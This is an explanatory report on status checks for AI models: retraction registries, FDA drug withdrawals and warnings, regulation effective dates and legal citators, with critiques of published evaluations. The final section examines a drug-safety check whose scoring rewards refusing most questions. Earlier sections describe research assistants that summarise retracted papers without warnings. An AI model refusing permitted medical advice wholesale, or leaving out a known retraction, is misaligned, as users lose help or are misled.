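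In about a quarter of Crossref's retraction entries, the notice has the same DOI as the retracted paper. A program can't use the DOI to fetch the notice separately and read the reason for the retraction. It also can't use the DOI to tell the two apart, as it could in the TIGIT case. In November 2026 the National Academies were still urging journals to link every notice to the affected article and to make the metadata free and machine-readable, which suggests that many journals do not yet do so.

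### What a retraction means

A retraction means the journal no longer stands behind the paper. It doesn't necessarily mean that the findings are false or that the authors cheated. Retraction Watch sorts reasons into 111 categories, including some that don't make the data wrong, such as missing patient consent and publisher mistakes like printing the same article twice.

Gracia counted the reasons for 12,651 retractions of papers that appeared to match entries in the peS2o training collection. The most common was error or unreliable results (27%), followed by manipulated peer review or paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers (22%). Duplicated or manipulated images accounted for 17%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. Only 7% of the notices cited fabricated or falsified data, but that figure understates fraud, since paper mills are fraudulent too and some of the image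 problems probably are. The matching was rough, so all the shares are approximate.

An assistant should not accuse anyone of misconduct just because a paper has been retracted. The National Academies want journals to assess a paper's reliability separately from any misconduct investigation, which also considers whether the authors acted intentionally.

Authors sometimes contest a retraction in court. In September 2026 a lawsuit over retracted papers on the abortion pill was heading toward an arbitration decision, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). The database has a notice type for reinstated papers but none for disputed retractions, so a program that reads only the notice type would miss the dispute.

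A correction fixes part of a paper and leaves the rest unchanged, while an expression of concern leaves open whether the paper is reliable. Crossref says the Retraction Watch database covers both less completely than retractions, so a search that finds no expression of concern is less reliable than one that finds no retraction.

Criticism on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, can be wrong and doesn't change a paper's official status. But critics often notice problems long before journals act, if journals act at all. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós reported in 2023 that only 21.5% of the publications accused of misconduct on PubPeer had received an editorial notice. An assistant could mention serious criticism without calling the paper retracted.

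### What an empty result means

If a lookup finds nothing, the paper has very probably not been retracted. Suppose an assistant checks three million papers and one in 3,000 has been retracted, the rough estimate used earlier. Of those 1,000 retracted papers, Retraction Watch would list 928 and miss 72, at the 92.8% coverage that Sebo and Sebo measured. The chance that a paper with no record has been retracted is then 72 in about three million, or roughly one in 42,000.

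Most of that reassurance comes from the rarity of retractions, so it weakens when the papers are already suspect. In the reference list that Metze's team gave to chatbots, 50 of the 132 papers had been retracted. With the same coverage, a registry would miss three or four of them, and about one in 24 of the papers with no record would be retracted. (In practice the result for that list would probably be better. Boldt was an anesthesiologist, and Retraction Watch's coverage of anesthesiology is 99%.)

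A paper with no retraction record may still be unsound, because journals leave many flawed papers unretracted. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 papers have serious flaws. The 2% is an assumption, but the PubPeer figure gives a rough idea of how often journals respond. If they issued notices for 21.5% of the 200, that would be 43 papers, and a registry with 92.8% coverage would list about 40 of them. Lookups would find no record for the other 160 flawed papers or for the 9,800 sound ones. Finding no record would therefore lower the chance of a serious flaw from 2% to 1.6%.

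Even this may be too generous, because editorial notices include corrections and expressions of concern, which Retraction Watch covers less fully. But some accusations on PubPeer are surely mistaken, which would make journals look less responsive than they are. An assistant can reasonably tell a user that it found no retraction on record as of a given date, but it should not call the paper verified on that basis.

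A lookup also covers only the paper itself. A review article that relies on the tamoxifen study has its own DOI, and a search for it will normally find no retraction. Tesseract Academy examined 391 heavily cited retracted works and found 43,683 citations made after the retractions, including 1,171 to Wakefield's paper. None of the citations to Wakefield's paper carries a warning that a program could read. Some citing authors discuss the retraction, but Bakker (2025), in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, puts the share of citations that acknowledge it at about 5%. Less famous papers also continue to be cited after retraction. In Gracia's random sample, 53% of the retracted papers had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction.

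## Registries for drugs, regulations and court rulings

Drugs, regulations and court rulings have no equivalent of the single free file that lists most retracted papers. Their status can change several times and in either direction, and it often depends on the country or the date. For US court rulings, the best records of status are behind a paywall.

### A withdrawn drug, a recalled batch and a new warning

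Someone who asks an assistant about a medicine may need to know that the maker has withdrawn it, that one batch is faulty, or that the label has a new warning, and each case calls for a different answer.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Tazverik (tazemetostat) in 2020 for a rare soft-tissue cancer and later that year for follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing cancer of white blood cells. In March 2026 its maker, Ipsen, withdrew it for all uses in all of its markets, "effective immediately" (Ipsen, 2026). According to the FDA, 18 of the 318 patients who took Tazverik in a lymphoma trial (5.7%) had developed new blood cancers by March 6, and three of the 18 died. No patients in the control group had developed new blood cancers.

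An assistant trained before March 2026 might still suggest Tazverik for either cancer. After checking the drug's status, the assistant should say that Ipsen has withdrawn it and explain why. If the user is taking Tazverik, the assistant should tell them to contact their doctor right away, because the trial's independent monitoring committee recommended that all patients stop treatment immediately.

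A recall may cover only a small part of a drug's supply. NDCList's *Drug Recall Enforcement Reports*, a third-party copy of FDA data, shows that IntegraDose Compounding Services began recalling 376 cassettes of the painkiller fentanyl on May 12, 2026, because the drug in them was too weak. A hospital pharmacist with those cassettes needs to know this, but someone asking how fentanyl works does not, because the recall does not cover fentanyl from other suppliers.

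Software that matches recalls by drug name alone would raise many false alarms. NDCList's copy held 17,681 recall reports in June 2026, so a search for a widely used drug will often find at least one. An assistant usually needs the manufacturer and the code on the package to tell whether a recall covers the user's supply. Without them, it can say what the recall covers and ask the user to check.

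Injectafer, an iron treatment injected into a vein, is still on sale but has a new boxed warning, the most prominent safety warning on a US drug label. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Injectafer, revised in August 2026, warns that the drug can cause severe and prolonged low phosphate, which can lead to softened bones and fractures. Doctors should now check phosphate before a repeat course in patients who are at risk or had their last course within three months.

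An assistant should therefore still mention Injectafer as a treatment for iron deficiency, along with the warning and the blood test. If it treated every boxed warning as a withdrawal, it could steer people away from a treatment they need.

### Where US drug information comes from

No single US source covers all three kinds of change.

| Source | What it records | How often it is updated |
|---|---|---|
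| DailyMed | The labels that companies have most recently submitted to FDA | Daily, weekly and monthly downloads |
| openFDA drug labels | The same submissions, in a format that programs can read easily | Weekly |
| Drugs@FDA | Approvals, approved labels and marketing status | Monday to Friday, in openFDA's version |
| Enforcement Report | Recalls | Weekly report, plus a searchable database |
| Drug Safety Communications | FDA's notices about new safety issues | As issues arise; six in 2026 by late November |

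The National Library of Medicine runs DailyMed, the obvious place to look up a drug label, but it posts the labels companies submit without reviewing them first. The library's *DailyMed Overview* warns that these labels may differ from the latest FDA-approved versions, which are in Drugs@FDA. DailyMed's labels are sometimes newer, because they can include stronger warnings that FDA is still reviewing. An assistant that quotes such a warning should not say that FDA has approved it.

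FDA's *Drug Labeling Overview* similarly cautions that the agency has not verified the label text in openFDA, its free interface for programs, and that the label on a package in a pharmacy may differ. openFDA updates its labels weekly, which can add several days' delay. A program that needs fresher labels can use DailyMed's daily downloads.

Labels can also help a program find what has changed since a model's training cutoff. The "Recent Major Changes" section of Injectafer's label dates the boxed warning to August 2026. If the model's cutoff is earlier than that, its information about the drug's warnings is out of date.

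Marketing status is easy to misread. Drugs@FDA sorts products into "prescription", "over-the-counter", "discontinued" and "none". An archived FDA glossary from 2004 defines "discontinued" as removed from the market for reasons other than safety or effectiveness. If FDA still uses the word this way, an assistant would be wrong to tell a user that a discontinued drug was unsafe. FDA updates its list of shortages and discontinuations every weekday, according to its *What's New Related to Drugs*.

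The Enforcement Report sorts recalls into three classes, with class I for the most serious hazards. Companies often announce a recall well before FDA has classified and posted it, according to FDA's *Enforcement Reports*. Since 2017 FDA has shortened this delay by also listing recalls it has not yet classified. A program that filters for class I could miss a dangerous recall in its first days because FDA may not have classified it yet. Users can also search the recalls by product description, recalling firm and code information, so they can look for a particular batch.

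FDA's *Drug Safety Communications* are the easiest source to read, but a poor one to rely on alone because the list is incomplete. As of late November 2026, it did not include Tazverik, because FDA had posted its notice about that drug on another page, "Drug Alerts and Statements". It also lacked a label change that FDA required on November 9 for GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, because of a rare but serious eye condition. A developer could reasonably assume that the list covers safety withdrawals, since it includes the 2020 request to withdraw the weight-loss drug Belviq and the 2022 withdrawal of approval for the lymphoma drug Ukoniq.

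The list can also lag behind a decision. Cure HHT, a patient organization whose outreach director petitioned for the Injectafer warning, says in *FDA Adds Boxed Warning to Ferric Carboxymaltose* that FDA granted the petition on August 13, 2026. The safety communication followed 19 days later, on September 1.

The FDA sometimes removes warnings too. In January 2026 it asked the makers of GLP-1 drugs to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts and behavior, and in 2020 it removed the diabetes drug canagliflozin's boxed warning about amputations. A model trained before those decisions may still frighten people with a warning that no longer applies. Status checks can therefore make an answer more reassuring as well as more cautious.

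### The same drug in the United States and the EU

Ferric carboxymaltose, the active ingredient in Injectafer, is also sold in the EU. Weeks after FDA added its boxed warning, the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was only starting to review the same risk, according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC)* (2026). The review covers all injectable iron medicines because doctors have reported similar cases with other products.

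The EU product information already lists low phosphate as a common side effect and recommends monitoring people who receive high doses or long-term treatment or who have known risk factors. The review began because some serious cases occurred after only one or two doses in people without those risk factors.

An assistant that checks only US sources might tell a patient in Paris that the medicine has a boxed warning, which is a feature of US labels. If it checks only EU sources, it might tell a patient in Chicago that regulators are still considering the matter. The assistant needs to know the user's country, or at least say which regulator its answer comes from. But the medical evidence is relevant in any country, so it would be reasonable to tell the Paris patient about the US warning too.

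### Labels also contain facts that other texts leave out

Even if a drug's status has not changed, its label may contain safety information that a model never learned. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) compared how often different texts mention a drug's indications (the conditions it treats) and its contraindications (the conditions that make it dangerous to take). For each of 574 drugs, they picked three indications and three contraindications from PrimeKG, a medical database. Because they compared facts about the same drug, famous drugs with long articles could not distort the result.

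Wikipedia mentioned 20% of the indications but only 10% of the contraindications. PubMed abstracts mentioned 26% and 11%, even though half of the team's searches looked specifically for side effects and contraindications. FDA labels, which were available for 472 of the drugs, mentioned 24% and 23%. The labels therefore covered indications and contraindications about equally, while Wikipedia and the abstracts covered indications about twice as often. All of these shares are low partly because PrimeKG often lists a narrow form of a disease where the label gives the broader one.

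A program has to read the whole label to get this advantage. The labels' "Contraindications" sections listed fewer than 3% of PrimeKG's contraindications. Most of the others that appeared in the labels were in the boxed warning, the general warnings and the advice for specific groups of patients.

Models showed the same imbalance when Rayeed and colleagues gave five-option multiple-choice questions to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. As the models grew from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, their accuracy on indications rose from about 32% to 50%. Their accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27%, slightly above the 20% expected from guessing. The models used contraindications well when a passage stated them, so an inability to understand safety information is an unlikely explanation. Gaps in the training texts may have caused the errors, but the team could not confirm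 this because it could not see what the models had trained on.

The team then gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a passage from the FDA label instead of one from Wikipedia and PubMed. On the 135 questions where the label named the contraindication, accuracy rose 15.8 points, from 40% to 56%. On the 211 where it did not, accuracy fell 4.9 points, so the average gain over all the questions was only about 3 points. The benefit of consulting labels thus depends heavily on whether the model can tell when a label does not contain the answer.

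These are small models, and much larger ones probably remember more contraindications. But general web pages on drug safety can also stay out of date for a long time. Rayeed and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Hwang, Bourgeois and Seeger that found more than a third of Wikipedia's drug articles had not been updated a year after an FDA safety warning. Rayeed and colleagues propose an agent that sends safety questions to labels and drug databases, but so far they have tested only its choice of source.

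### Regulations depend on the date

A US federal regulation can be final and published but not yet in force. The Federal Register, the government's free daily journal, gives each new rule a publication date and an effective date, which may be weeks or years apart. The Code of Federal Regulations arranges the rules by subject. Its free online edition, the eCFR, adds changes as they take effect and also shows a rule's text on earlier dates.

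A rule can change in several ways after publication:

- An **amendment** replaces part of the text, sometimes only a number or a deadline.
- A **stay** suspends the rule, or part of it, while an agency reconsiders it or a court hears a challenge. The wording stays the same, but nobody can enforce the suspended part for now.
- A **repeal** removes the rule. The agency normally has to publish another rule to do this, with its own effective date.

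The Federal Register shows what an agency did on a given day, so a search there may find a rule that the agency later amended or repealed. The eCFR shows the rules with those changes included. But it normally changes only when the agency publishes a new document, so a rule that a court has blocked can still appear there unchanged. An assistant that finds a rule in the eCFR should be careful about saying that it is enforceable, especially if the rule is new and controversial.

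The answer can depend on the date, as with FDA's new format for drug codes. The National Drug Code (NDC) identifies a drug product and its package. The recalled fentanyl cassettes, for example, have the ten-digit code 71139-6030-1. FDA has issued a final rule that gives all NDCs a uniform 12-digit format, and the National Library of Medicine says the rule takes effect on March 7, 2033.

Suppose a pharmacist asks an assistant whether the 12-digit format is in force. In December 2026 the answer is no, although the rule is final and its text is public. The answer becomes yes on March 7, 2033, unless the rule is amended, stayed or repealed before then. An assistant could get this wrong by overlooking the effective date in 2026, or by repeating its 2026 answer after the rule takes effect.

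The date of the question is not always the date that matters. If a lawyer asks in 2034 about a shipment from 2032, the assistant needs the rule that applied in 2032. A check that simply fetched the current version would give the wrong answer even though the registry was completely up to date. The assistant should first work out which date the question is about and then look up the text for that date. (Some rules also set a later date by which companies must comply, so it may need to look for that too.)

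The new format will also affect drug status checks. Software that expects 10-digit codes could fail to match a 12-digit code to an older recall record and report that it found no recall. Developers will need to convert codes between the two formats.

### What later courts can do to a ruling

A court ruling's standing depends on what other courts later say about it, rather than on an effective date that can be looked up. Some of these later statements matter much more than others.

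A higher court **reverses** a ruling when it changes the outcome of the same case on appeal. A court **overrules** a ruling when it declares, in a later case, that the earlier ruling is no longer binding precedent. For example, in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the US Supreme Court overruled two of its own recent rulings, *Booth v. Maryland* (1987) and *South Carolina v. Gathers* (1989). A lawyer who relied on *Booth* today without mentioning *Payne* would make a serious mistake.

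When a court **criticizes** a ruling, it disagrees with the reasoning but does not cancel the ruling, often because it has no power to do so. The ruling may still bind other courts, but relying on it is riskier. When a court **distinguishes** a ruling, it decides that the ruling doesn't apply because the new case's facts are too different. This is routine and usually leaves the ruling as strong as before for cases with similar facts.

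An assistant should not present an overruled case as current law, but it can still cite a case that a court has distinguished. If it treated all negative mentions alike, it would discard much valid law. A later court may also overrule a case on one point and leave the rest intact, so the assistant needs to know which point the user is relying on.

### How editors build citators, and where they go wrong

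US lawyers check rulings with a citator. The main ones are Shepard's on LexisNexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reports that these services employ teams of legal editors to analyze how new decisions treat earlier ones. The editors choose a label such as "criticized by" or "distinguished by", and the citator turns the labels into colored flags that warn the reader.

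Editors make mistakes, and the citators often label the same case differently. Demir and Canbaz report that comparisons by William Taylor in 2000 and Paul Hellyer in 2018 found that the services missed or mislabeled a substantial portion of negative treatments. They do not give an overall rate of disagreement, but they reuse part of Hellyer's data, which covers 239 pairs of cases. In each pair, the later case cites the earlier one, and at least one citator had marked the treatment as negative. Hellyer judged that ten of these citations (4%) were neutral.

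Some disagreement reflects real ambiguity. For 46 of the 239 pairs, Hellyer accepted more than one label as correct, even after setting aside the pairs on which reasonable experts might disagree. The difference between "criticized by" and "questioned by" rarely matters in practice. It matters much more if one citator marks a case as overruled and another shows no warning. An assistant with access to only one citator can't detect this kind of conflict.

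### Free databases have the rulings but not their status

Most people who ask a general assistant about the law do not subscribe to a citator. The best-known free alternative in the United States is CourtListener, a nonprofit's large collection of court opinions. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that it is incomplete and does not show whether a ruling is still good law. Commercial providers may charge up to $100 for a single query. Canada's free database, CanLII, has generally complete coverage of judgments since 2001, so the shortage of free case law is not inevitable.

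Gaps in a free database can cause a different kind of false alarm. Liu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find invented citations in legal briefs, including 132 correct citations for which CourtListener returned nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 66% of these fake and GPT-5 called 25% fake. GPT-5 did better because it more often looked for the case elsewhere. An empty result in CourtListener is weak evidence that a case does not exist and no evidence of whether it is still good law, whereas an empty result in a retraction database is good evidence that a paper has not been retracted.

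Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided searching case law altogether because they lacked data on whether rulings still stood. For *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, they worked with New Jersey's public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer. They considered a search tool for all state and federal rulings but worried that it would return ones that were no longer good law. They cite an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. The share of all decisions is lower if that figure covers only appealed decisions, but reversals are probably still far more common than retractions, which affect roughly one paper in 3,000.

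The team instead built a search tool for the office's own legal briefs. It covers 2,896 briefs from the past 25 years, along with internal documents and public directives, some of which alert defenders to overturned cases. This is a sensible compromise because experienced lawyers wrote the briefs and the defenders already trust them. But a brief from 2005 may rely on a case that a court overruled in 2015, and the tool can warn about that only if someone in the office has written an alert.

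### Can models do the editors' work?

Developers could build a free citator from public documents if a model could read later opinions and classify how they treat a ruling. Two studies have tested parts of this task.

Demir and Canbaz gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3 30B the 239 pairs of cases from Hellyer's study and asked them to label how the later case treated the earlier one. The models chose either from a detailed list of labels or from five broad categories: invalidated, criticized or questioned, limited or distinguished, conflict noted, and neutral. An answer counted as correct if it matched any label that Hellyer had accepted.

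Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the five broad categories, at 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini scored highest on the detailed labels, at 67.7%. Most of the pairs belong to one category, which makes these scores less impressive. A program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65% on the broad categories, and one that always answered "distinguished by" would have scored 55% on the detailed labels. In one of its two runs on the broad categories, Qwen3 scored 53%, which is worse than always giving the most common answer.

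The most important category for a status check is "invalidated", which includes overruled and reversed cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 21 of the 30 examples in this category. It also misread five of the ten neutral citations as negative. Ten is a small sample, but the result is concerning because every pair in the test came from a list of suspected negative treatments, while most citations in ordinary opinions are neutral. A similar error rate there would give lawyers many false alarms.

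One error shows why the task is hard. In a case that cited *Kail v. Heckler* (1984), the court corrected the claimant's overly broad reading of *Kail*. One model wrongly concluded that the court had narrowed *Kail* itself.

It is unclear how much text the models had to read. Demir and Canbaz write in one place that they supplied only the paragraphs that discuss the earlier case, and in another that they supplied the full opinion. If the models saw only those paragraphs, they didn't have to find the relevant passages themselves, and their scores would probably be lower on full opinions.

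Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five models on full Supreme Court opinions. They collected 236 pairs of cases in which a majority of the Court explicitly overruled the earlier decision in the later one. Half of the overruling opinions were longer than about 17,600 words. In three tasks, the models read each overruling opinion and had to name the case or cases it overruled, say whether it overruled a particular case, and say whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

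| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed a real overruling | Rejected an impossible one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

Some answers marked wrong in the first column were partly right, because the model named only one of several overruled cases. Others were impossible, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answer that *Garland v. Washington* (1914) had overruled a case from 1925. Qwen3's scores on the first two tasks are so low that a technical problem may partly explain them, although Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

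The second column doesn't show that the two best models make different kinds of errors. GPT-5 wrongly denied 55 of the 236 overrulings and answered "unknown" for three, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly denied five and answered "unknown" for 131. GPT-5 has the better score, but Gemini's errors would be safer in a status check. A lawyer who gets the answer "unknown" can look up the case, but one who is wrongly told that it has not been overruled may cite it.

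GPT-5 named the overruled cases correctly for 82% of the opinions since 1954 but only 35% of those from before 1882. The 35% figure is rough because the oldest group had just 17 pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also did somewhat worse on older opinions. Changes in legal language and in how judges cite cases could explain this.

The test doesn't measure how often models wrongly claim that a later case overruled an earlier one. The correct answer was always "true" in the second task and always "false" in the third, so a program that compared only the dates and assumed that the later case had overruled the earlier one would have scored 100% on both. To measure these errors, researchers would also need to ask about later cases that cited an earlier one without overruling it.

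Both studies also gave the models the later opinion that mattered, so they didn't test the hardest part of a citator's job, which is finding that opinion. A lawyer who wants to know whether *Booth* is still good law has to find *Payne* among all the later opinions that cite *Booth*. If the collection lacks the overruling opinion, even a model that reads perfectly will miss it. Missing opinions are a practical concern, since Demir and Canbaz could retrieve the later opinion from CourtListener for only 239 of the 329 pairs they started with.

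The models in both studies date from 2025, and newer ones very likely read long opinions better. That would make a free citator more realistic, but it would not fill the gaps in CourtListener. For now, an assistant without a commercial citator can report a later ruling it happens to find, but it has no good basis for telling a user that a case is still good law.

The table compares the three fields in the United States.

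| Field | Who issues the status | What identifies the item | How fast the status changes | Is access free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | FDA and the manufacturer | Drug name or National Drug Code; package codes for a recalled batch | On any day; public sources follow within days or weeks | Yes |
| Regulations | The agency that made the rule, or a court that blocks it | Title and section of the Code of Federal Regulations, plus the relevant date | Often on a date announced in advance; a court can act at any time | Yes |
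| Court rulings | Later courts; citator editors classify what they did | Case name and citation | With any new ruling, though editors must then find and label it | Many opinions are free, but full citators require payment |

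## Where in the process the check can sit

A developer can run a status check at three points: on a whole document collection before anyone asks a question, on each document as the assistant retrieves it, or on the draft answer before the user sees it. The choice determines which mistakes the check can catch and who has to maintain it.

| Where the check runs | What goes in | What comes out | Main gaps | Who maintains it |
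|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the collection | Every document's identifier and a copy of the registry | A collection with withdrawn items removed or labeled | The model's memory, users' own files, changes since the last update | The owner of the collection |
| At retrieval | Identifiers of the few documents found for one question | The same documents, each with its current status | The model's memory, documents without an identifier | The developer of the search tool or connector |
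| On the draft | The text of the answer | An approved, revised or withheld answer | Claims that name no source or product | The developer of the assistant |

### Cleaning the collection in advance

A research tool with its own library of papers can check for retractions overnight. A program downloads the Retraction Watch file, compares its DOIs with those in the library, and removes or labels the matches, so the tool needs no lookup when it answers questions the next day. Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science, chose to leave retracted papers out of its AI research assistant's answers, according to its *Retraction awareness*. Tay recommends the same default to anyone building such a tool.

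But removing a retracted paper from the collection does not remove what the model learned about it in training. If a user asks about the TIGIT paper after the tool has removed it, the search will find neither the paper nor any sign of its retraction, and the model may answer from what it learned in training. The offline models that Thelwall tested missed more than 80% of famous retractions, so the answer would probably treat the paper as valid. Labeling reduces this risk because the paper and its warning both stay in the collection.

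A collection is also only as current as its last update. Elicit updates its 138 million papers weekly, while EBSCO, which sells library databases, says it updates its metadata daily. Updates can introduce errors. The preprint *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* reports that OpenAlex received accurate records from Crossref but reduced them to a single yes-or-no field, "is_retracted", and misclassified papers as a result. The errors also reached other services that used OpenAlex's data. A tool that deleted every paper marked as retracted would have lost valid papers, and its users would have been unlikely to notice.

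When a search tool doesn't show a retracted paper, even an expert can find it hard to tell whether the tool filtered it out or never had it. Tay searched several tools for a 2020 paper that its journal had quietly retracted in June 2021. SciSpace showed it only after Tay narrowed the search to the right year and journal, and Elicit never showed it. Tay suspects that some tools rank retracted papers very low, but Elicit may not have had this one.

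### Checking each document at retrieval

A single question usually brings up only a few documents, so the software can look up each one live. Zitnik Lab, a biomedical AI group at Harvard, built a function for this and documents it in *Retraction Tools*. The function takes one DOI, queries Crossref, and returns a yes-or-no retraction flag and the type, date and DOI of every notice. The lab recommends running it before citing a paper, because the search functions for PubMed, OpenAlex and Europe PMC return papers without their retraction status.

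Without such a lookup, whether a tool reports a retraction depends on luck. When Tay asked about a famous retracted paper, Ai2 ScholarQA described the criticism and the retraction. It gave no warning about the 2021 retraction, which no other journal article had discussed. Tay thinks the tool had learned of the first retraction from papers that cited the study. Undermind missed the famous retraction but reported the 2021 one, apparently because its record for that paper had "RETRACTED" in the title.

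An assistant can also retrieve the correct status and then leave it out of the answer. Scite's assistant and Primo Research Assistant, a library search tool, both retrieved records marked as retracted and summarized the papers without a warning. Tay suggests having ordinary code insert the retraction label next to the citation, so that the warning doesn't depend on the model.

Files that users upload never pass through the tool's collection, so the upload is the first chance to check them. Tay gave OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models, a PDF with a large retraction stamp and asked for a summary. Neither mentioned the retraction. Tay proposes extracting the DOI from the file, looking it up and warning the user if the paper has been retracted, even if the PDF doesn't show it.

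A check on each retrieved document still misses unretracted papers that cite retracted ones. Third Iron, which makes software for libraries, marks these as "second order" retractions. Its *About Article Retractions* cautions that such a paper may have nothing wrong with it, since authors often cite work that has little bearing on their results. An assistant that warned about every such paper would often worry users for no reason. To avoid this, it would have to read how the paper uses the retracted source.

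### Checking the draft

Only a check on the draft covers what the model adds from memory, because it examines the whole answer before the user reads it. In the TIGIT case, the software would find the paper's title in ChatGPT's draft, look up the DOI, detect the 2024 retraction and send the draft back for revision.

EndNote, Clarivate's reference manager, similarly shows human authors a warning next to a retracted reference when they insert it into a Word document. A draft check depends on the quality of its data, though, and EndNote missed many retracted papers in the 2024 test by Bakker and colleagues.

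Claims that cite nothing, such as a statement about how TIGIT works, are hard to check. The software could search for papers that make the same claim, but it might find a dozen, most of them still valid, and one retraction among them would not refute the claim. Checking a draft works better for drugs and court rulings, because an answer that recommends a drug nearly always names it, and one that relies on a ruling usually gives the case name.

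Checking a draft makes the user wait, and revising it makes the wait longer. A developer could therefore clean the collection every night and check drafts only when they name a drug, a ruling or a paper that did not come from the collection.

### Matching a sentence to a record

Wherever the check sits, the software has to match some text to the right registry entry. For papers, a DOI is usually enough, but people write the same DOI in several ways, so the software first has to put it into a standard form. Elicit, for example, strips the web address and converts the rest to lowercase.

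When there is no DOI, Elicit matches papers in a user's library by title, but only if the authors or the year also match. This rule would wrongly match the TIGIT paper to its retraction notice, which has the same title and authors. A status check would be more reliable if it also required the year to match and checked whether the record is for an article or a notice.

A drug's name is a less reliable guide because it can cover several products. Bromfenac, an anti-inflammatory drug, was once sold as an oral painkiller. The maker withdrew that product, but eye doctors still use bromfenac eye drops, for instance after cataract surgery. An assistant can reasonably mention the drops to someone recovering from that surgery, but it should not suggest bromfenac capsules for back pain.

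A program that looks up a drug only by name can wrongly reject it or wrongly accept it. If it searches the web for "bromfenac withdrawn", it will find reports about the painkiller and may reject the eye drops. If it searches current US drug labels, it will probably find only the eye drops and may conclude that bromfenac is also acceptable by mouth. One function in Zitnik Lab's *Fda Drug Labeling Tools* retrieves label information about abuse and dependence by drug name, with no field for the route or the product. Software that uses it has to read the returned labels to see which route and product they cover.

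Status also depends on the country. According to the *List of medicinal products withdrawn because of adverse drug reactions*, the psoriasis drug acitretin was first withdrawn in 1990, in the Netherlands and France, because it can cause birth defects. Doctors elsewhere kept prescribing it, with strict precautions for women who could become pregnant. The list gives the year of the first withdrawal, so an assistant would also need to check whether the drug has since returned.

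Some databases make these distinctions. DrugBank's *Datasets Overview* describes records of approved and withdrawn products for more than ten regions. Malaysia's Ministry of Health, in *Cancelled Pharmaceutical Products* (2025), lists individual products whose registration the national regulator has cancelled. A match there means that one product has lost its registration in Malaysia, but not that other brands of the same drug have or that the active ingredient is unsafe.

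To check a sentence about a drug, the software needs the product, the route of administration, the use and the country. The draft will often leave out the country and sometimes the route.

### A draft check for withdrawn drugs

In June 2026 Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested a draft check for drugs. One model plays every role in their system, under different instructions:

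1. A router decides whether the question is medical. Other questions go to an ordinary chat with no check.
2. The model, told to act as a clinical expert, drafts an answer that recommends a treatment.
3. An extractor reduces the draft to a treatment and a condition, such as rofecoxib and chronic osteoarthritis. (Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, is a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because of heart risks.)
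4. An auditor searches for withdrawals, bans and safety alerts and labels the treatment safe or unsafe.
5. If the treatment is unsafe, the model gets its name on a list of banned drugs and tries again, up to three times. If it finds no safe option, it refuses to recommend one.

The team wrote 103 multiple-choice questions in which the most plausible answer was a drug that regulators had withdrawn, banned or given a boxed warning. Five open models answered them with and without the check.

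| Model | Unsafe answers without the check | Unsafe answers with the check | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 99.0% | 37.9% | 61.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.1% | 38.8% | 59.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.2% | 40.8% | 53.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.3% | 35.9% | 54.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 99.0% | 35.9% | 63.1 |
| Average | 96.1% | 37.9% | 58.3 |

Osama and colleagues report a reduction of about 53% across the models, but in their own results the average fell by 58.3 percentage points, or 60.6% of its original level. The figure of 53 fits only GPT-OSS 120B, which improved the least.

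The improvement is large, but the comparison was not fair. Without the check, the models had to explain why "the correct option" was correct and end with its letter, which left no room for refusal. The instructions used with the check explicitly allowed the model to say that no option was safe. Some of the improvement may come from that permission rather than from the check itself.

The scoring also seems to count every answer except a refusal as unsafe, so a program that refused every question would have had an unsafe rate of zero. Without the check, GPT-OSS 120B chose the flagged drug in 79 of the 103 questions, but its unsafe rate corresponds to 97 unsafe answers. In the other 18 of those 97, it chose a different option, which may have been a good treatment.

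These results therefore don't measure needless refusals. If only refusals counted as safe, the models refused to answer about 62% of the questions when the check was on, and nobody knows how often another option would have helped the patient. The test also had no questions in which the auditor should have approved the obvious choice, because every intended answer was a flagged drug. A useful check has to approve the obvious choice most of the time, since most drugs that doctors recommend are still on the market.

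Mixing boxed warnings with withdrawals adds to the problem. Doctors still prescribe many drugs that have boxed warnings, yet a system that refused to recommend any of them would do well on this test. The auditor's instructions are to check whether a drug is banned or withdrawn. If it correctly found that a drug with a boxed warning was still on sale, it would approve the drug, and the scoring would count that as a failure. Osama and colleagues do not say how many questions involved boxed warnings, so it is unclear how many of the remaining unsafe answers were of this kind.

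Technical failures may account for others, since 14% to 26% of calls to the system's components failed, depending on the model. The auditor's instructions also list "No withdrawal status found" as a reason to label a drug safe, so the auditor would label a withdrawn drug safe if the search missed the withdrawal.

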